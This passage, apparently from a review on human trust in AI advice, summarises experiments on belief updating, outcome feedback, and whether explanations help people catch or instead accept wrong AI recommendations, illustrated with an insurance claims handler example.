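A direct test of the formula compares it with people's own estimates of accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to use a simulated AI assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials each. In every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and learned whether it was correct. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

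To find each person's S, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 70% and expects to move to just under 73% after a success has an S of about 10. The researchers set S at 10 for some participants whose answers did not give a usable figure.

On average, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When a person's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The claims handler might likewise begin to trust the tool on hail damage because it had done well on collisions.

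The average combined two very different kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed all 7,200 trials and found that the reported belief did not change in 67.3% of them and changed by less than five percentage points in 76.4%. The paper then calculated a slope, which shows how far reported beliefs moved for each point of movement that the formula required. The ideal learner would have a slope of 1.

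| Reports included | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports with enough data to classify | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Leaving out sequences best described as no change | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

For example, suppose the formula requires the handler to lower her estimate by six points after each of two failures. Her slope is 0.5 if she lowers it by three points each time, but also if she ignores the first failure and lowers it by six points after the second. The reanalysis suggests that the second pattern was common. However, choosing only the reports that changed tends to raise the slope, so the figure of 0.949 does not show that people were nearly ideal learners whenever they paid attention. Biswas and colleagues use it only to describe what made up the average.

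A person may learn from an outcome without changing her rating. If a success moves the handler's belief from 0.70 to 0.727, she may not bother to move the slider, especially if she thinks in round numbers. The ideal updates also get smaller as cases accumulate. After ten outcomes, a success should raise a belief of 0.7 by only about 0.014. Participants had to give an estimate 30 times, so they may also have grown tired of adjusting it. People were more likely to change their reports when an outcome was further from what they expected, which fits the idea that a change in belief must pass some threshold before they report it.

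Some of the participants who never changed their reported estimates probably did fail to learn, though. They saw outcomes about as surprising as everyone else did, but their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end. Among the other participants, the average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. Seeing outcomes can correct people's beliefs, but judging by the reports, it did not do so for everyone.

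### Early and late errors

People's trust sometimes depends on the order of outcomes, though an ideal learner's final belief does not. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with an image classifier that named insects and other arthropods. All participants saw the same 40 images, 19 of which the classifier got right. One group saw all the correct answers first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. Half of the participants had little or no knowledge of entomology, while the rest had taken at least a year of university courses in it.

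Under the formula, an ideal learner with a starting belief of 0.7 and an S of 10 who saw the correct answers first would end up with a belief of 0.52, after a rise to 0.90. One who saw the wrong answers first would also end at 0.52, after a fall to 0.23. Average trust over the session should therefore differ between the groups, but both should judge the classifier equally accurate at the end.

Among experienced participants, those who saw the correct answers first gave a higher estimate of the classifier's accuracy afterwards than those who saw the wrong answers first. The first group's trust started high and fell as the errors appeared, as 21 of the 28 described in their own words. In the other group, trust started low and rose only slightly. Eight of these 27 people said their trust had increased, 11 expressed strong distrust, and five said their trust had decreased even though the classifier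 was improving. One participant noticed the improvement but had already seen mistakes that were "too scandalous" to forgive.

Among novices, order made no significant difference. They trusted the classifier throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell when it was wrong. Nourani and colleagues never told participants the correct answers, so only people who knew insects could see the classifier's record. Every image came with an explanation highlighting the parts an expert would use to identify the animal. These explanations did not help novices discover that the classifier was wrong more than half the time, nor did they restore the trust of experienced people who had seen it fail early. But because everyone saw the explanations, the experiment cannot show whether trust would have differed without them.

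People may recover better from a bad start if they return to the system over several days. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people used a housing website in three sessions within a week. In each session, participants searched for two homes that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could ask an intelligent system for a suggestion and check it against the list. They earned a small bonus for finding the right home. The system's advice was accurate in some sessions and inaccurate in others, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust after each session.

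First impressions strongly influenced trust, which changed slowly from session to session. Yet trust recovered, and even improved significantly, when consistently accurate sessions followed a faulty first one. The housing website's users therefore behaved more like the ideal learner than the entomologists did. One likely reason is that a faulty first session on the website contained only two searches, whereas the entomologists had watched the classifier get 21 animals in a row wrong.

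A single error seems to do less lasting damage. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm, which made an error either early or late. Self-reported trust fell after either error, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

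The formula also gives a smaller reaction to late errors, without assuming any special tolerance for them. In the handler's case, a failure on the first claim lowers her belief by 0.064, but a failure after ten successes lowers it by only 0.04. The smaller reaction to late errors in the legal experiment is therefore compatible with ideal learning, but the lasting difference between the two groups of entomologists is not.

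Not every experiment has found that early errors do more harm. In one experiment summarised by the Berlin University Alliance, people rated a system as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ. If participants fill in the questionnaire at the end, a late error is fresher in their minds and the system has had less time to make up for it. Most participants may also have missed the errors, according to the summary.

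### Explanations and outcomes in the same experiment

None of these experiments varied both explanations and knowledge of outcomes, which would test the view most directly. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) varied both in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again with predictions from an AI model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their estimates.

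In the second round, the researchers varied both the explanations and the feedback that participants received. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model in general, and others saw a chart of the factors behind each prediction. Within each of these groups, some participants also learned after each couple whether there had been a second date, which the researchers call outcome feedback. They measured its effect on the weight of advice in standard deviations.

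| What participants received | Effect in the first experiment (95% confidence interval) | Effect in the second experiment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| General explanation | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Explanation of each prediction | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Feedback increased the weight participants gave the AI's advice in both experiments. Explanations had smaller and less certain effects, which depended on how the researchers treated cases where a participant's first estimate was already close to the AI's. Ahn and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by their results but judge one another largely by intentions.

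The results support the weaker claim, that explanations matter less than outcomes, better than the stronger claim that they don't matter. The estimated effects of explanations are about a third to a half as large as the effect of feedback, and their intervals overlap with those for feedback. If seeing a system's record made explanations redundant, explanations should have had more influence in the groups without feedback, but any such difference was too small or too uncertain to detect.

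Participants' accuracy did not rise as much as the weight they gave the AI's advice. Feedback reduced their errors in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was small enough to be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. The gain from feedback was limited partly because it also made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's advice rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, someone first estimates a 25% chance, sees the AI predict 50% and moves to 75%, which is a weight of advice of 2.

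This makes it harder to interpret the higher weight of advice as greater trust. Someone who trusted the AI completely would adopt its prediction, not go past it. Feedback may have encouraged people to overshoot because every outcome was yes or no, so an estimate of 60% could seem too cautious once they learned that the couple had gone out again. At least some of the effect of feedback could therefore come from a change in how people made estimates rather than from greater trust.

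Changes in participants' behavior from one couple to the next are clearer evidence of learning. As in the memory experiment, people reacted to being misled. When those with feedback had followed the AI away from a better first estimate, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple. Those without feedback, who could not find out that they had been misled, showed no such drop.

### When people never learn the outcome

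Many users of AI tools do not find out whether the advice was right, or find out only in some cases. The claims handler gets a report on each claim she sends to an investigator, so she learns when the tool has flagged an honest customer. When she follows its advice to pay a fraudulent claim, nobody investigates, so her record of the tool leaves out the frauds it missed. Other users have to wait years, as with financial advice, or cannot tell whether the advice or something else caused the result, as with a failed job application.

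Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lu and Yin that people judge a system by how often it agrees with them when they have little feedback on its performance. This works reasonably well for someone who is usually right, but a novice who makes the same mistakes as the system will take its errors as signs of accuracy.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people can learn about a language model without feedback. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer each time. In one experiment, it was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer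 to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

| The assistant's record on the first four questions | Adopted its wrong answer on the fifth, with feedback | Adopted its wrong answer on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

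When students received feedback, they relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Its record made no significant difference without feedback, and even after giving four wrong answers it persuaded nearly half of the students to give up a correct answer. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as making more mistakes than the consistently right one, but found the two about equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only when students saw evidence of errors, as one would expect if learners are optimistic and react most to failure.

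Even a visible record did not help students recognise the particular case in which the assistant was wrong. Two-thirds of those who had seen it answer four questions correctly accepted its wrong answer to the fifth. Their trust was consistent with its record, but that record contained no information about the fifth question.

The assistant's arguments mattered as well as its record. On the fifth question, 17% of students who saw only the assistant's answer adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the assistant.

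## The view that explanations make people accept wrong advice

The students who discussed a question with an AI assistant that was wrong gave up correct answers more often than those who saw only its answer. Many researchers suspect that explanations of recommendations can have the same effect, because an explanation usually gives the reasons for a recommendation but not the reasons against it. Suppose the claims handler's tool wrongly recommends paying a hail claim. The explanation might list the customer's 12 years without a claim and the storm reported in his town that week. Both facts are true and make payment look reasonable, but the photographs show rust in the dents, so the dents must be older than the storm. If the handler had seen only the recommendation, she might have looked at the photographs for longer.

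People who hold this view agree with many designers that explanations raise acceptance, but they expect people to accept more wrong recommendations as well as more correct ones. Overreliance (accepting wrong advice) would then rise while underreliance (rejecting correct advice) would fall. An explanation that helped people judge the advice would reduce both. The most useful experiments therefore measure the effect of explanations separately for correct and wrong advice.

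### Excuses and empty reasons

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported an early finding of this kind. University students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

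An ideal learner loses some confidence in a tool each time it fails. But if the handler hears that the tool sometimes mistakes reflections for dents, she may dismiss its next error as one of these cases and barely lower her confidence. This helps if the tool is reliable and she would otherwise have overreacted, but if the tool is poor, it leads her to ignore good evidence against it.

Other researchers have studied reasons that contain no information. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researchers had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the researchers were in a rush, and 93% agreed when told only that the researchers had to make copies. Researchers call explanations like the last one, which add no information, "placebic", after the placebo pill.

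*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, for example, that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The third read that the algorithm had calculated calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and also saw how certain the system was.

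| Result | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Median agreement that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These results are only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. In addition to an empty reason, the placebic text promised a better result from the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the word "because".

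Poor explanations do not always reassure people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. A smaller share of these people followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could lower trust and that even meaningful ones did not make people trust a bad classifier. People evidently pay some attention to the content of an explanation, and may reject advice when the reasons seem wrong to them.

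### When people and AI are about equally accurate

By 2020, many experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their scores, whether or not it helped them judge the advice. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but they would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 87.0% of the time.

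Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For both tasks, some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review highlighted the most influential words or a telling phrase, and the explanation for a logic question was a short written argument. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

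Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a drop of about five percentage points on the eight cancelled a gain of one point on the 42.

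Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less. If so, seeing a system's record can protect people from a persuasive explanation, but only if they can recognise the mistakes when they recur. On the other two tasks, explanations misled people even with feedback after every answer.

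Researchers have since found similar effects with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that when people had no way to check a model's answers, both reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made them accept more answers, correct or not. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations tended to increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions.

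### Scores for job applicants

Perhaps these explanations failed because nobody had designed them to expose mistakes. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested explanations that should have made errors easy to spot. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, based on earlier ratings by graduate students in work psychology, and three were 40% too low.

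Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had raised or lowered the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, office software skills and English. When a score was too low, the researchers made the bars too negative as well. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against her, and so did her English to some degree, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants could have found the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

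Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that people would detect errors when a score differed from what they expected. Someone who has read a good CV expects a good score, so a poor one should make her suspicious. The chart should make the conflict more obvious by showing which facts the algorithm got wrong. To test this, the researchers asked participants after each applicant whether the algorithm had given the score they expected.

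The low scores did surprise people. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the greatest violation of expectations, low scores averaged 3.36 and accurate ones 2.74. Participants' own ratings differed from the low scores by an average of 26.9 points and from the accurate ones by 14.7. In the researchers' mediation analysis, violated expectations accounted for 5.3 points of this 12.3-point difference. Surprise may not be needed to explain the rest, since someone who rates an applicant mainly from the CV will end up further from a score that is too low. Violated expectations also accounted for essentially all of the effect of accuracy on reported trust and on how competent people thought the system was. As in the experiment that added text to explanation charts, the mediation analysis cannot establish that violated expectations caused these effects.

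However, the charts did not make the low scores more surprising. Although they contained visible evidence of the error, they had the opposite of the intended effect, and people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores. They made little difference to how people used accurate scores. The effect on the use of wrong scores was small, with the charts accounting for only about 3% of the variation in how far participants moved away from the low scores. It also came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted before the experiment that explanations might convince people without helping them understand.

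Participants with charts did not report more trust than the others, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and accounting for this did not change the main results. But the errors were large and always in the same direction. Smaller errors might surprise people less and give them less reason to question the score.

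### When people know something the AI does not

The job applicants' charts gave participants a chance to spot an error, but they had to make the comparison themselves. An easier test is to tell people outright that the AI is missing something important. The handler often knows something important that the tool has no record of, for example when she noticed on the phone that a customer's story kept changing.

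In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether each of 40 new candidates should be hired. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience and, for the last 20, a rating of personality fit, as if from an interview. The AI never received this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

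The formula that determined the right answer gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. The AI lacked the personality fit rating, which carried about 40% of the total weight. People were more accurate than the AI when they had that rating and less accurate when they didn't.

Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. They earned money for each correct decision but received no feedback. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others watched a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning appear word by word.

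| Average result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching the AI's, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final answers matching the AI's, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all groups followed the AI less once they had information it lacked, and their decisions improved. But seeing the AI's reasoning kept people closer to its recommendations, and they gained less from their own knowledge. Their gain may have been smaller partly because the reasoning had already modestly improved their accuracy on the first 20 candidates. Even so, when people had the most cause to disagree with the AI, agreement was about four points higher with reasoning than without it.

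This result is hard to attribute to carelessness about the AI's limits, because participants had committed to their own answer and knew exactly which fact the AI was missing. Real reasoning traces may affect experts differently, though. A doctor may trust her own knowledge more than someone doing a simplified hiring task would, or she may find the reasoning more convincing because it uses the language of her profession.

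### Why a wrong explanation can persuade

Researchers have suggested three main ways that explanations could lead people to accept wrong advice. People may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, find fluent text easier to believe, or feel that they have understood the recommendation and therefore check it less. These mechanisms can work together, but they predict different results. If people take explanations as a sign of competence, those who see them should rate the system as more capable. If fluency persuades people, well-written text should do so even when its content is irrelevant. If people rely on a feeling of understanding, they should report understanding more, perhaps without rating the system any higher.

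*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the competence mechanism. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw a feature-importance explanation. Each participant made an average of 1.0 harmful switches, from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

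People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent, and people who thought it competent made more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues estimated the size of each path in standard deviations:

- Through trust in the AI's competence, greater perceived transparency went with more harmful switches (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211).
- Through a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, it also went with more harmful switches (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).
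- Apart from these two paths, it went with fewer harmful switches (−0.255).

The total is 0.173, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent were misled more often. The path through responsibility suggests that people also check less carefully because the decision no longer feels like their own.

But the experiment controlled only who saw explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Explanations raised perceived transparency by 0.192, and multiplying this by 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trust in competence is associated with harmful switches than that explanations cause them. In the experiment with job applicants, explanations did not raise perceived competence.

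Evidence for the fluency mechanism is less direct. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations of a model's forecasts of a household's electricity use for a given week. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. They estimated the size of each forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In some cases they received the explanation written for that forecast, and in others they received one written for a different week.

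| Written account | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of text significantly improved the estimates. Both raised confidence by similar amounts, although the increase from the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that fluent text serves as a reason to trust a forecast rather than as help in judging it, but they present this as a hypothesis because language models may not respond to text as people do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which examines how errors and a confident tone in a model's reasoning affect users, describes earlier findings that people often rely on surface plausibility. However, fluency cannot explain the result with job applicants, because those explanations were bar charts.

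The feeling of understanding fits that result better. Participants who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, against 2.58 for the others, but were no better at detecting wrong scores. The placebic explanations in the meal app, which explained almost nothing, also made people feel that they understood the algorithm. Neither experiment shows that this feeling caused people to follow the advice, and in the art experiment, people who felt they understood the recommender better did not choose more of its suggestions. Hunsicker and colleagues also point out that people may have taken the charts as a sign of openness, which the study did not measure.

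### Whether following a mostly correct system is sensible

Defenders of explanations can reply that accepting more wrong advice may be a reasonable price for accepting more correct advice. For decisions with two possible answers, the trade-off is:

change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × w

Here a is the share of recommendations that are correct, g is the increase in the share of correct recommendations a person follows, and w is the same increase for wrong recommendations. Suppose the tool is right on 80% of claims and explanations raise both shares by five percentage points. The handler's accuracy then rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she does best by following them all, so an explanation that persuades her to do so is useful even if she learns nothing from it.

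In the first half of the hiring experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more and became slightly more accurate, which supports this reply. Sometimes the gains and losses cancel out. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode fewer wrong recommendations when they also saw predicted outcomes, but accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions.

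The defence fails if people already follow most of the correct advice, because explanations can then add little benefit. In the example of 15 claims, even following the tool blindly would not have raised the handler's score. In the study of job applicants, explanations changed only how people used the wrong scores, so no gain offset the loss. Participants still moved an average of 14.7 points away from accurate scores, so they could have benefited from relying on those more.

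It also fails when people have good reasons of their own to disagree. A tool's overall accuracy is then a poor guide, because only its accuracy in the cases where it and the person disagree matters. In the second half of the hiring experiment, the AI's recommendations were still useful, but people who knew a candidate's personality fit had become the better judges. In the car experiment, the researchers altered the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants lost more correct answers than they gained by switching to its advice, and they couldn't discover this because they received no feedback.

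A normally accurate system can become unreliable when its inputs change. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by corrupting the past consumption figures that their forecasting model used, then asking language models whether each forecast was reliable. With sound inputs, written explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 95.0% to 98.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. With corrupted inputs, the explanations lowered it from 30% to 15%, because they presented the corrupted figures as if they made sense. On these figures, taken at face value, explanations would improve judgements overall only if more than about 82% of inputs were sound.

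Accuracy is also the wrong measure when some mistakes cost much more than others. Suppose that in every 100 claims, explanations lead the handler to get four decisions right that she would have got wrong, and one wrong that she would have got right. Each of the four saves her employer $500 by sparing an honest customer an investigation, but the new mistake costs it $20,000 on a fraudulent claim. Her accuracy rises by three percentage points, but her employer loses a net $18,000.

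## The view that explanations help when they make advice easier to check

People who accept wrong advice could often have checked it. The claims handler could open the photographs of the hail damage and see the rust in the dents, but this takes time, and most of the tool's recommendations are right. Some researchers think people in her position weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the recommendation easier than doing the task alone. A list of reasons for paying the claim doesn't help much, because she still has to search the file for what it leaves out. If the explanation described the dents as fresh and included a close-up of them, she could see the mistake in seconds.

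### When a check is worth making

The reasoning can be put as an inequality. A person checks a recommendation when:

believed chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the handler believes that the tool is wrong on 20% of claims and that a check would catch 90% of its errors. If the loss from a wrong decision is 1 and her effort is measured on the same scale, the expected benefit of checking is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18. Going through the whole file requires an effort of 0.25, so she skips the check. An explanation that takes her straight to the right photograph reduces the effort to 0.10, so she checks.

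Learned trust can undo this. Say she starts out believing that the tool is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had based that belief on ten past cases. If she learns ideally, ten correct recommendations in a row would raise her estimate to 90%. The benefit of checking then falls to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and even the quick check is no longer worth making.

| Believed error rate | Benefit of checking | Full check (cost 0.25) | Quick check with the explanation (cost 0.10) |
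|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | Skipped | Made |
| 10% | 0.09 | Skipped | Skipped |

These numbers are invented only to illustrate the mechanism, but they also show that overreliance can be a sensible choice. If the tool is wrong on just 10% of claims, each quick check takes slightly more effort than it is worth. But if the handler has merely seen a lucky run and the true rate is still 20%, each check she skips saves 0.10 in effort and gives up 0.18 in expected benefit.

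An explanation can affect both sides of the inequality. If it lowers the cost of checking to 0.10 but also convinces the handler that the tool is wrong on only 10% of claims, she won't check. This view is therefore compatible with the finding that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds a similar trade-off into a formal model of learning with an AI assistant. In the model, people are less likely to check when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and more likely when they are more confident in their own judgement. Each check also strengthens their memory of the rule they applied. Someone who stops checking an accurate assistant may therefore get worse at judging without it. In the handler's case, a later check would then be less likely to catch an error. Trattner tested the model only in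 simulations, without data from people.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a person should check rather than whether to check. In one example, an error in a draft takes an average of five minutes to find and another ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. When errors are much more common than that, trusting the AI too much wastes far more time than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. One who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes.

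Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This shows that the mechanism can work when the costs are explicit, as they were in the reviewer's instructions. People rarely know these costs and may not weigh them as precisely.

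### Mazes of different sizes

The view took shape in 2022 and 2023. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports the main experiments, five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

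| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to a small maze (10 by 10 squares) or a medium one (25 by 25) | No clear difference |
| Added a highlighted path to a large maze (50 by 50) | Lower |
| Described the path in words instead of highlighting it, in medium and large mazes | Higher |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, in large mazes | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
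| Raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, in large mazes | Lower |

Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a highlighted path, but following them through a maze takes much more work. People given the written directions relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. The highlighted path therefore helped because its information was easier to use. The written directions also did not increase overreliance, which they might have done if the mere presence of an explanation made people trust the AI.

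People seem to value explanations for the effort they save. In the last study, participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

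Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why explanations failed in earlier experiments. The beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used were perhaps too easy to need an explanation, and the written arguments about logic questions were hard to follow. The explanation would not have made checking the advice much easier than doing the task alone in either case.

These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They do not test the account's claims about learned trust, because the researchers tried to hold trust constant. Participants learned which answers were right only during training, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The explanations were also ideal, since every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke the rules.

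### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a computer science problem such as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take extremely long, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

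Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the remaining images herself. Her accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, which is better than either alone. If she couldn't check the AI's answers, she would do best to ignore them.

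Whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check depends on the question as well as the format. Suppose an AI highlights text to support its answer. A reader who asks where Albert Einstein was born can check the answer by reading one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that names the city of Ulm. But if she asks whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects proves little, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To check that answer, she has to read the rest of the review, which is the task she wanted help with.

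On this view, an explanation does not need to describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, evidence that settles the question is more useful than a faithful list of the inputs that counted most, even if the AI never used that evidence. Many researchers have tried to make explanations faithful to how the AI works, which matters for engineers who want to find faults in a system.

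Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier research. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's recommendations and confidence figures had produced the same benefit without explanations. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. Deciding in advance which explanations allow verification would be a harder test.

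### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

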